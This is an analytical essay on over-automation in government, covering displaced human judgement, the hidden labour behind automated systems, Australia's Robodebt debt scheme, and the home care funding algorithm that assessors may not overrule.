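# Over-automation in public services: displaced human judgement and the hidden labour behind AI systems

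## What over-automation means and why governments automate

Public agencies make very large numbers of decisions about people. They assess who needs care, renew people's licences and benefits, raise debts against them, and write the records that later decisions rely on. Officials used to do nearly all of this. Software now does a growing share, sometimes by preparing a file for an official to sign and sometimes with no official involved. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces, whether or not an official formally approves it.

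Over-automation means automating a task beyond the point at which the organisation can still notice, understand and correct the system's errors. By this definition, an agency could let software decide every case without over-automating, provided that somebody finds out when results are wrong, can work out why, and has the power to correct them. It could also over-automate by automating a single small calculation, if nobody who still works there knows how the calculation works.

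Critics of automation in government tend to conflate two claims that need different evidence. The first, about displaced judgement, is that automating too far weakens the oversight and competence of public staff. The second, about hidden labour, is that automated systems depend on human work that their public descriptions leave out. Either could be true without the other. An agency might keep many skilled caseworkers and still rely on contractors it never mentions, or it might publish every hour of maintenance while its staff no longer understand how the system reaches its results.

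The kind of software also affects how officials can find errors. A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written, such as stopping a payment when reported income exceeds a threshold. An official who can see such a rule can spot a mistake in it. To build a learned model, engineers instead give a program many past examples with known answers. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs closely match those answers, then applies the same numbers to new cases. There may be no written rule to read, so officials have to find errors by comparing the model's outputs with what turned out to be true.

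Several well-known cases of over-automation involve no machine learning, although most of the current argument is about AI. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) describes Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients, as running on a simple averaging of annual earnings. The online employment service that Australia planned for 2022 was to generate jobseekers' plans from fixed rules and automatically add demerit points when people failed to show that they were following their plans.

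### Why front-line officials have discretion

The judgement in the first claim is what lawyers and administrators call discretion, an official's legal and practical freedom to judge an individual case. In the classic account, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Lipsky (1980) looked at teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, and argued that their daily decisions and routines in effect become public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

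Lipsky argues that frontline workers keep their discretion partly because some situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions. No manual could tell a police officer how to handle every hostile encounter. Other situations call for a response to the particular person. The public wants equal sentences, for example, but also wants judges to notice what is unusual about a defendant. Rules themselves can enlarge discretion, as when welfare regulations were so bulky and changed so often that staff could only apply them selectively. Lipsky adds that discretion persists because it supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker.

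Staff with discretion can make up for a bad rule. American law once barred Veterans Administration hospitals from treating outpatients, except veterans awaiting admission. Doctors apparently used the exception to treat people they never expected to admit. When the agency allowed outpatient care, the pre-admission list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months. Software enforcing the rule as written would have turned many of those patients away, and nobody would have recorded this as an error.

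Lipsky held that this work requires judgement "that cannot be programmed". In 1980 a program meant a list of written instructions, and the remark is now dated as a claim about what software can do. Another observation in the book is more relevant today. Legal services offices trained receptionists to sort callers by the problem they rang about, and Lipsky pointed out that a caller may have a more pressing legal problem without knowing it. A lawyer might discover that problem in conversation, but a form collects only what its designers thought to ask.

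Computers had narrowed officials' freedom to use their judgement long before anyone proposed to remove it. Considine and colleagues use an existing distinction between three kinds of bureaucracy. In street-level bureaucracy, citizens deal with an official. In screen-level bureaucracy, the official works through a computer that records and steers each decision. In system-level bureaucracy, the software decides and the remaining staff mainly help people use it. The worry about displaced judgement applies most to system-level bureaucracy, but officials who work through a screen can also lose the habit of judging.

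### Bainbridge's ironies

Three years after Lipsky's book, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people do badly at the job that automation leaves them. The paper is about industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Its argument is based on earlier studies, not a new experiment.

Over-automation begins when a designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates everything possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. That leaves two duties, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

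Operators need practice to keep the skills required to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. An operator who has spent years watching the machine gradually becomes more like a novice again. Operators also lose knowledge of the process, because people recall easily what they use often, and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, so the plant depends on skills that their successors never had the chance to acquire. Operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average. Operators of manual plants would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but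 an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

Laboratory work on vigilance, going back to 1950, found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse problem is that if management installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as they come. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, with no clear standard for doing so, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

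Deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over part of a task, is only half of the argument. The other half would apply even to an operator whose skills were still fresh.

Bainbridge suggested remedies that stop short of returning plants to manual control, including a period of hands-on work in every shift, simulator training, and systems that fail obviously instead of deteriorating unnoticed. Where a person must monitor the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. The final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training.

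Bainbridge's point about vigilance does not apply very well to a benefits office. A caseworker reads files and rarely has to act within seconds, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when free of time pressure. Her points about fading knowledge, and about checking a computer that outperforms the checker, still seem to apply. The office is worse off than the plant in one respect, because a letter wrongly refusing a benefit looks exactly like one correctly refusing it, and the agency may learn of the mistake only if the recipient complains or somebody audits the file.

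Agencies usually respond to such worries by putting a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the system's output before it takes effect. This safeguard helps if reviewers override the system when they should, replacing its result with a different one. Two habits could prevent that. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believed.

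### Ghost work

Bainbridge's paper opens with a remark by earlier engineers that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them. The second claim starts from this observation. *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019), by an anthropologist and a computer scientist, gave the hidden part of such work its current name. The term refers to the human labour behind apps, websites and AI systems that the public does not see, often because companies intend it that way. Over five years, Gray, Suri and their team collected more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses in the United States and India. Much of what they found was platform work, meaning paid tasks assigned through an online marketplace, usually to people treated as self-employed.

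The labour begins before a model exists. Data work means collecting, labelling, checking and cleaning data for AI systems. Annotation is the part that attaches labels to text, images or sound so that engineers can train or test a model on them. Gray and Suri's example is an image search for "camelback couch". The software needs at least a few hundred pictures of such couches that somebody has labelled, and it then checks whether the shapes in a new picture resemble the labelled ones more than the rest. One of the people doing this kind of labelling, a stay-at-home father, had to look up what a camelback couch was. A model that sorts letters to a benefits office by urgency would likewise need letters that somebody has already sorted.

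Automated systems need more human work after launch. Uber's software compared drivers' selfies with the photographs on file. If the two didn't match, which could happen when a driver shaved off his beard, the software suspended the account until a remote worker had checked both pictures under a time limit. Gray and Suri estimated that about one in every hundred American pickups led to such a check, or 13,000 a day. Laws and forms also change, and somebody has to update the software to match. Correction work means finding and repairing a deployed system's errors, whether staff, contractors or the people affected do it. Australians who disputed a Robodebt notice did this work without pay, waiting a long time to reach the department and then documenting that their original declarations had been right.

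The hidden labour behind a rule-based system is the work of maintaining it and correcting its mistakes. Anyone who looks only for labellers will miss this work, because a rule-based system needs no annotation.

Gray and Suri propose a "paradox of automation's last mile", by which every attempt to remove human labour creates new tasks for people. This is well documented as an account of how the AI of the 2010s came about, but it is weaker as a law about the future. Their examples depend on what software could not do in 2019, and models have improved so much since then that the human work behind any given task may shrink even while new tasks appear. They also studied work done mostly for companies, so it is unclear how much government systems depend on similar work. What data workers earn is a separate question from whether a system needs them.

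### The case for automating

The human alternative to automation was often bad, and none of this shows that caseworkers should keep doing what software could do. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, adopted a rule that offered applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many staff wanted to keep serving their traditional clients, elderly poor whites, so they told favoured applicants how to get treated as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. Lipsky, who recounts this, saw such favouritism as a product of the job, since workers with too many clients do for some what they cannot do for all. Software that applied the vacancy rule to everyone would have reduced the favouritism but not ended it, because housing managers also failed to report vacancies, and a program cannot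 allocate a flat that is missing from its records.

Besides consistency, another argument for automation is workload. Courts in many countries have limited budgets, too few staff and growing caseloads. *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* (2025), from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares its members' policies), gives the resulting backlogs as a likely reason why so many AI projects are in the justice system. Long delays also weaken the case for leaving decisions to judges, because a person waiting two years for a hearing gets little benefit from the judge's discretion in the meantime.

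Automation can also spare people unwanted contact with the state. Considine and colleagues report that when a birth is registered in the Netherlands, the child receives a number, which software uses to prepare a claim for child benefit. The parents verify the claim, and an algorithm decides on payment. For jobseekers, online services can mean no bus journey to an appointment, no sanction for missing it, and less of the humiliation that many report from visits to job centres. Considine and colleagues think automation also makes agencies somewhat less responsive to unusual circumstances. People whose circumstances are ordinary may still be much better off.

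The best-known estimate of how much government work could be automated comes from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. In *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), Straub, Hashem and colleagues estimated that UK central government carries out about one billion transactions with citizens a year across some 400 services. About 143 million of these are complex but repetitive, and the team rated 84% of those highly automatable. Saving one minute on each complex transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work annually.

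Using a method from labour economics, the team broke each service that involves a decision into tasks and scored how routine the tasks are. The transaction volumes are less certain than the headline suggests. Figures existed for only 118 of 377 services, though these included most of the largest, and the team estimated the rest mainly from visits to each service's web page. Central government employed about 500,000 civil servants, more than half of them in service delivery, so a saving of 1,200 person-years is less than half of one per cent of the delivery workforce. Saving ten minutes per transaction would make a much larger difference, but the study did not observe any service saving time. When the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* repeated the estimate, it implied that automating 84% of the transactions would save 1,200 person-years, whereas the original figure is a hypothetical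 saving based on one minute per transaction.

The estimate is probably too cautious by now about what is technically feasible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) records that AI systems overtook human experts on a widening range of well-specified tasks between 2023 and 2026. Whether a task is routine is no longer a good guide to whether software can do it.

### How far governments have gone

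The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that governments in 35 of the 36 member countries with data used AI in at least one area. The share of countries using it in internal processes rose from 70% in 2023 to 86% in 2025, and the share using it in public services rose from 67% to 75%. Governments used generative AI, which produces text or images on request, mostly to help staff draft, search and summarise. The report also describes a Brazilian system that scans public purchasing for fraud and error and helped cut audit processing from 400 days to 8.

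These percentages measure how many countries use AI but give little indication of how much each one uses it, since a country counts as a user whether it runs one chatbot or a hundred systems. Germany and the United States did not take part. The OECD (2025) had found many projects stuck at the pilot stage. Even so, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) counts over 1,500 British public contracts for AI, worth a reported £3.35 billion, in *AI and the Public Sector*, written for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group. Surveys of AI probably also miss a good deal of older software. Officials suggested to the OECD that agencies no longer report traditional applications as AI because they have become so commonplace. These are often the rule-based systems that make decisions about people.

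The figures on finding errors are more relevant to over-automation. Of the 36 governments, only 14 require a risk assessment before deployment, 11 audit systems afterwards, 8 have a channel for citizens' feedback or complaints about AI, and 10 report measuring impact. Governments without these checks have not necessarily automated too far, since ordinary appeals and attentive staff may catch mistakes, but many would struggle to show that they haven't. The OECD warns that hype and pressure to cut costs may push governments into automating quickly, and recommends a more gradual approach developed with public servants.

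### What would confirm or refute each claim

If automation displaces judgement, people should get worse at finding and fixing errors as software takes over their cases. Researchers can test this by giving reviewers a batch of results with known errors and checking whether they catch as many as officials who decide the same cases unaided. They can also measure how well an office's staff perform without a system before and after it is introduced, and compare any change with that in a similar office that did not adopt it. Case histories can show how long a wrong decision was repeated and who noticed it.

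The claim would be weaker if heavily automated agencies caught their errors as quickly as others did, or if staff relieved of routine work handled hard cases better. A scandal alone is little evidence either way, because caseworkers make mistakes too, and we would need to know their error rate to compare. A low override rate is also inconclusive, because it is equally consistent with staff approving decisions without checking them and with the software being accurate. The field evidence on loss of skill is still thin and disputed, as Margondai and colleagues stress.

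The claim about hidden labour is that AI systems depend on human work and that this work is concealed. Testing for dependence means counting the hours people spend on annotation, maintenance and correction, including the hours of those whom the decisions affect, and checking whether the work persists years after launch. Testing for concealment means comparing that count with the agency's contracts, budgets and public descriptions. The claim fails for a system if the hours fall to almost nothing or the agency lists them openly. How much work there is matters as much as whether it exists. Straub and colleagues imagine saving one minute on each transaction. If one transaction in a hundred goes wrong and someone spends an hour and forty minutes correcting it, the whole saving is lost.

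## Robodebt: Australian welfare debts raised without a human check

The Australian government ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Software compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office, and the government demanded money from people who did not explain the difference. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on this comparison alone. Much of the evidence comes from a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel documents and testimony. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

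### How officers checked debts before 2015

The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had matched its records against the tax office's for years before Robodebt, and it treated a mismatch as a reason to review a file. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer searched the file for an explanation and then contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay information. The department decided whether to raise a debt only after these checks.

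A mismatch often had an innocent cause. Recipients declared their earnings each fortnight, while employers reported a total that could cover a whole financial year. Pay periods did not always match Centrelink's fortnights, so honest people could easily make small mistakes. Much of the officer's job was to find out when the person had earned the money. Officers used an average instead only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that it matched their real income.

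In early 2015 the department proposed to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years, about fourteen times as many per year as its officers had been reviewing. The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from this proposal. Paying officers to read that many files would have reduced the savings, so the department planned to handle most cases online with as little staff involvement as possible.

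| Step | Before 2015 | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the mismatch | An officer searched the file and contacted the recipient | The recipient had to explain it online |
| Getting pay records | The officer could require them from the employer | The recipient had to find old payslips or ask the employer |
| Deciding when there were no records | The officer went to the employer before raising a debt | Software averaged the employer's total and raised a debt |

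The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, but it now asked them about jobs they had held up to five years earlier. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients were embarrassed to let a former boss know they had been on benefits. The staff who designed the letters deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online, and the department told its compliance officers to send people there too. Recipients were now doing work the officers used to do, without pay or the officers' legal powers.

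### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned or received in that fortnight. The software had only the employer's total, so it divided that evenly across the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. They correctly report zero income and receive the full payment. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. This rule is only an illustration, but it shows how the calculation goes wrong:

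- Averaged income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425 a fortnight
- False debt: A$425 × 13 = A$5,525

The department could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,077.50.

The worker and the employer both reported the income correctly here, and the error comes entirely from losing the dates. If the same person had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, the average would have been accurate. Averaging would also have done no harm if the employer had stated the exact period of employment, because the software would then have put A$2,000 into each of the 13 working fortnights and nothing into the others. False debts therefore fell mainly on people with irregular work, who are a large part of the population that unemployment benefits are meant to support. Murphy (2021), the Federal Court judge in *Prygodicz v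 Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, thought this should have been obvious to the minister and senior officials.

Answering the letter did not necessarily help. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned. The worker in the example would see the correct figure of A$26,000 and confirm it, and the software would then average it, just as it did for people who never replied. The screen showed no warning that this would happen, and the later debt notice did not explain the calculation.

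The software also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, treated certain allowances wrongly, and counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. The department had scheduled user testing of the screens for 2017, after the launch.

### The scale of the scheme

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week, starting as many cases each week as its officers used to review in a year.

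In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. From this, the Royal Commission inferred that about 60% of planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they would be based on averaging. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. The actual share was higher than 60%. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

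Over the life of the scheme, the government unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, using methods that included cutting their current benefits, taking their tax refunds and hiring private debt collectors. Holmes's inquiry learned that a number of people had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them.

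Robodebt did not deliver the expected savings. The department had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency staff to handle enquiries. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) puts the net cost at about A$565 million, excluding the further compensation the government later agreed to pay.

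### Why the warnings did not stop it

Staff noticed the problem early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, raised concerns in early 2016. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that she wrote to the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, in February 2017 because she feared that others were misleading Campbell about how much the process had changed. Taylor told the department, "We should not be the ones stealing from our customers," which a minister later quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. Taylor retired in July 2017.

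In January 2017, another long-serving Centrelink worker went to a journalist with a list of the system's main errors. Among other errors, the worker reported that officers were not allowed to check the automated result against evidence that the person or employer had already supplied. Staff could see that a debt was wrong and still have no permission to fix it. The minister's office publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, but the department was introducing a manual check, which Holmes took as tacit confirmation that some of the complaints were valid. Managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and throughout 2016 their briefings to the minister left out what staff were telling them.

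The tax office supplied the data but knew little about how the welfare department used it. In July 2017 the tax office's director of data management, Tyson Fawcett, told the department to agree to an urgent meeting or "cease and desist", according to The New Daily's *ATO passive in providing robodebt data* (2022), but the scheme ran for two more years.

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of its members set debts aside because average income could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The department disagreed with these rulings but did not appeal. It looked for other evidence in those cases, as the tribunal had directed, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had little chance of learning that the argument had worked. Appeals are supposed to reveal a system's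 mistakes as well as correct them, but each successful appeal here corrected only one debt.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had the best chance to end the scheme. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. When the Ombudsman began to investigate in early 2017, the department at first supplied only a newer, more favourable opinion. When pressed for the earlier advice, it falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system had technical problems but that its rules accurately captured the legal requirements. Ministers and officials cited this report against critics until the scheme ended.

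An outside law firm advised in a draft of August 2018 that averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft and did not act on it. Two welfare recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. That September, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, also advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without other evidence. The minister announced in November that the government would stop raising debts from averaged data alone, and it began refunding the money in 2020.

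### The Royal Commission on automation

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Holmes as saying that removing the human element at the outset "was a key factor in the harm it did". Holmes also thought that automation done well could make services faster, cheaper and easier to reach. She said Parliament had amended many statutes piecemeal to allow automated decisions, without setting standards for which decisions agencies should automate or how people could understand and challenge them.

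The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Where an agency uses automated decisions:

- people whom a decision affects should have a clear path to a review
- the agency's website should disclose the automation and explain in plain language how it works
- the agency should make its business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine.

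Holmes also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness and ease of use.

The recommendations on automation require only that people can find out how the software decides and get its decisions reviewed. They don't require a human in the loop, although a lawyer IDM interviewed took the main message to be that "there should have been" one.

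A plain explanation would probably have made the most difference. If the letter had warned people that the department would spread their annual earnings evenly over the year, many of those who confirmed a correct total would have objected. Publishing the rules would have helped critics but would not have been enough, since the Ombudsman examined the scheme's business rules and still concluded that they followed the law. People already had a right of review, but the department limited its effects. To address that weakness more directly, Holmes recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on social security and that the agencies alert senior officials to significant rulings. Holmes also wanted front-line staff to have proper channels for reporting problems, with managers obliged to respond.

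In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. Legal reform has been slow. An independent member of parliament introduced a bill with safeguards for automated decisions in September 2026, and OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) listed it as still before parliament that month. Australia's algorithm for home care is a more practical test of whether agencies have complied.

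### Corruption findings and a second settlement

Holmes referred six people to Australia's federal National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015 while the two departments prepared the proposal for cabinet, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

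The investigators found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. They included Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister. Holmes had concluded that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and chose to stay silent, but the anti-corruption body applied a narrower legal test. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors. Its findings rest on the balance of probabilities, and a criminal court could not have heard some of the most important admissions.

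The courts also changed their view of what officials had known. When Murphy approved a first settlement of about A$112 million in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up". After the Royal Commission uncovered new documents, the claimants appealed and added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. Beach wrote that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, "it certainly became clear by 2017". Because the parties settled, no court has tried the misfeasance claim.

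SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for the new settlement. That works out at A$3,800 each before the litigation funder takes its A$35 million. The government will also pay up to A$60 million for processing the claims. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028, thirteen years after the first pilot, as the expected start of payments to people who choose an individual assessment.

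### Was the software to blame?

One could read Robodebt as a case of lawbreaking and dishonesty in which the software only increased the scale. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, took a version of this view in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, arguing that the scheme failed because people misjudged what the machine could do.

Several facts support this reading. Government lawyers identified the central flaw before the system existed, so the problem was not that the system was too complicated to understand. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the programme, in which staff carried out the process but still used the tax data to raise a debt if the person did not respond. A staff member doing the division by hand would have calculated the same false debt of A$5,525 for the worker in the example.

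The department carried out 220,439 reviews under the first online version of the scheme, before 2017. It carried out another 928,751, about four-fifths of the total, under the two later versions, after newspapers, welfare groups and its own staff had explained what was wrong. Not every review led to a debt, so this share doesn't measure the harm exactly, but honest answers to the Ombudsman in early 2017 could have prevented much of it.

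Illegality can't fully explain the harm. If parliament had passed a law in 2015 allowing averaging, the worker would have lawfully owed A$5,525 for income they never received while on benefit. The old process would have caught this error, because an officer who asked the employer for pay details would have learned that the job lasted 13 fortnights. Officers before 2015 worked with the same kind of tax data, and some used averages, but they investigated before raising a debt. The department dropped that investigation because the projected savings depended on doing without it. The manual version of 2015 had already dropped it, which suggests that the harm came from removing the check, whether staff or software then issued the demand.

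The software's speed also mattered more than the word "multiplier" suggests. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed 57 years for the 1.15 million reviews. A department that raises false debts slowly has time to hear complaints and stop, but Robodebt had raised nearly 100,000 debts based on averaged income within about four months of its full launch. Such failures can apparently also happen without the kind of dishonest advice given in Australia, since software in Michigan produced false findings of fraud against unemployment claimants.

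The scheme most plausibly needed both bad legal advice and the lack of human checks. Honest legal advice would have stopped it in 2015, however the department planned to run it. An officer's call to the employer would have stopped most of the false debts, even if the advice had been just as bad. Dividing the blame more exactly would require the error rate of the old manual reviews.

Robodebt is strong evidence that automation displaces human judgement by weakening oversight, but poor evidence that it does so by eroding competence. Bainbridge's operators gradually forget how the plant works, whereas Taylor and her colleagues recognised that the debts were wrong because they still knew exactly how to assess income. The department had taken away their authority to act on that knowledge, which retraining would not have restored.

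## Australian home care: assessors who may not overrule the algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much government-funded help older Australians can get at home. A trained assessor still interviews each person, and an official called an assessment delegate still approves the result, but neither may overrule the algorithm's level of ongoing funding when they think it is wrong. Robodebt's staff were in a similar position, but in home care the restriction is imposed by legislation, and the government openly defends it as a fair way to share limited money.

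The programme, Support at Home, pays for services ranging from light housework to nursing visits. The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, the software assessors fill in during the interview.

### From interview to funding level

A qualified health professional assesses the person at home or by phone, usually in 45 to 90 minutes, according to Eastern Health, a public health service in Melbourne. A relative, carer or advocate can sit in. The assessor enters the answers into the tool, along with the results of any specialised tests the person needs.

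The tool includes 11 validated instruments, which are standard questionnaires or physical tests that researchers have checked against what they are meant to measure. Assessors use only the ones that apply. The version the government trialled in 2023 had a depression scale for older people, two incontinence scales, a mobility index, and tests of memory and thinking, including one for Indigenous Australians.

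The algorithm then works through three layers. The clearest description is in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a bundle of internal emails and briefing papers that the department released under freedom of information law:

1. Function: what the person can and cannot do.
2. Met need: how well the person's current help covers what they cannot do.
3. Compounding factors: complications that make this person's situation harder than that of someone with the same abilities and the same help.

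For example, an 84-year-old woman might be unable to shower or cook safely on her own and be growing forgetful, with a daughter who comes three mornings a week. The first layer deals with her need for help with showering and cooking, and the second with how much of that help her daughter already provides. The third would deal with any complication, perhaps the forgetfulness, that makes her harder to care for than someone with the same needs and family help.

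The Aged Care Rules 2025, which have the force of law, set out the first two layers as conditions. The third is a set of regression equations, which give each factor a numerical weight and add up the results. Statisticians normally estimate such weights from past cases. The tool is therefore mostly a rule-based system with a statistical component, although ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page by the national audit office, calls the algorithm rules-based. The equations are not in the Rules, so a family could follow the first two steps by reading the law, but not the third.

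The algorithm may find a person ineligible for ongoing home support, place them in the older Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or put them in one of the eight ongoing classes listed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home claims and payments business rules guidance* (2025). *Support at Home classifications 1–8*, a guide by the care provider Trilogy Care, gives the annual budgets at launch as A$10,731 for class 1, A$21,966 for class 3, A$29,696 for class 4 and A$78,106 for class 8. A person wrongly put in class 3 instead of class 4 therefore loses A$7,730 worth of care a year. A separate algorithm gives each person a priority category, which affects how long they wait for their budget.

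The algorithm can't produce anything until skilled assessors have done a great deal of work. They completed more than 200,000 assessments in the 2024–25 financial year. At the 45 to 90 minutes Eastern Health gives for each, that is 150,000 to 300,000 hours of interviewing, excluding travel and paperwork. ANAO records A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts with the organisations that employ the assessors. By the standard set out earlier, the system depends on human labour but hardly conceals it, since the contracts are public and the department praises the assessors' skill in its own talking points.

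### How the department restricted the override

The tool has an override function that lets an assessor who disagrees with the algorithm select a different outcome, with a prompt to enter a reason. In November 2025, the department kept this function but narrowed the cases in which assessors could use it.

| What the assessor wants to recommend | Override allowed from 1 November 2025? |
|---|---|
| A different class of ongoing home support, such as class 4 instead of class 3 | No |
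| Restorative care, a short period of help to regain abilities | Yes |
| The end-of-life pathway | Yes |
| Transition care, usually after a hospital stay | Yes |
| Residential care, permanent or short-term | Yes, if the assessor is not also recommending ongoing home support |

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 7* (2026), dated June, still has instructions for overriding the algorithm to recommend restorative or end-of-life care. Oddly, an assessor may use clinical judgement to recommend that someone move into a nursing home, but not to recommend one more class of help so that they can stay at home.

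Assessors got very little notice of the restriction. The department sent it out in version 8.1 of the assessment manual on 31 October, the day before the new system began, while officials telephoned the assessment organisations to explain it. The script for those calls presented the change as a clarification. An anticipated question in the department's question-and-answer sheet was more direct, beginning, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The department answered that assessors still exercise judgement when they choose instruments and fill in the tool. In response to another question, it said that assessors could not override the algorithm for First Nations people, though they should consider using culturally appropriate instruments.

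Assessors had to stop overriding the algorithm because section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 requires the delegates who decide a person's classification to follow the criteria in the Rules. Section 81-10 of the Rules defines who belongs in each class, so a delegate has no legal power to approve class 4 for someone whose answers meet the criteria for class 3. After Robodebt, it is hard to fault officials for insisting that staff stay within the law. But governments write such rules themselves, under powers that an act gives them, and these Rules could have included an exception for unusual cases. The department justified the lack of one on grounds of consistency.

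On 1 November the department also began monitoring overrides regularly. It planned to raise any that fell outside the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, at first in a "supportive and educational" way. An organisation whose assessors often disagreed with the algorithm would therefore have to explain why to the department, which pays it.

This kind of monitoring can show the department whether assessors are complying, but it shows very little about whether the algorithm is right. When assessors were freer to override the algorithm, they gave a written reason each time, so the department had a record of cases in which a trained person who had met the applicant thought the result was wrong. Those overrides were probably the department's easiest way to learn about the algorithm's mistakes, and it has now largely given them up for the eight ongoing classes.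 The department also welcomed feedback and promised to monitor the algorithm's outcomes, but counting how many people are placed in each class does not show how many belonged in a different one.

### What the 2023 trial tested

Nobody trialled the algorithm before its rollout, according to Aged Care Guide, an information site for families. The site reported that this emerged at Senate estimates, the hearings in which senators question officials about spending. The department has repeatedly pointed to the 22,000 assessments behind the algorithm. Both statements can be true, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and the algorithm came afterwards.

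In April 2023 the department began a three-month pilot, mainly to gather enough data to refine the system for sorting people into classes. It collected 22,002 assessments. Data used to build an algorithm cannot also show how well the algorithm works on people outside that data. Testing that requires new cases and a standard for comparison, such as the class experienced clinicians would choose or the care people turned out to need.

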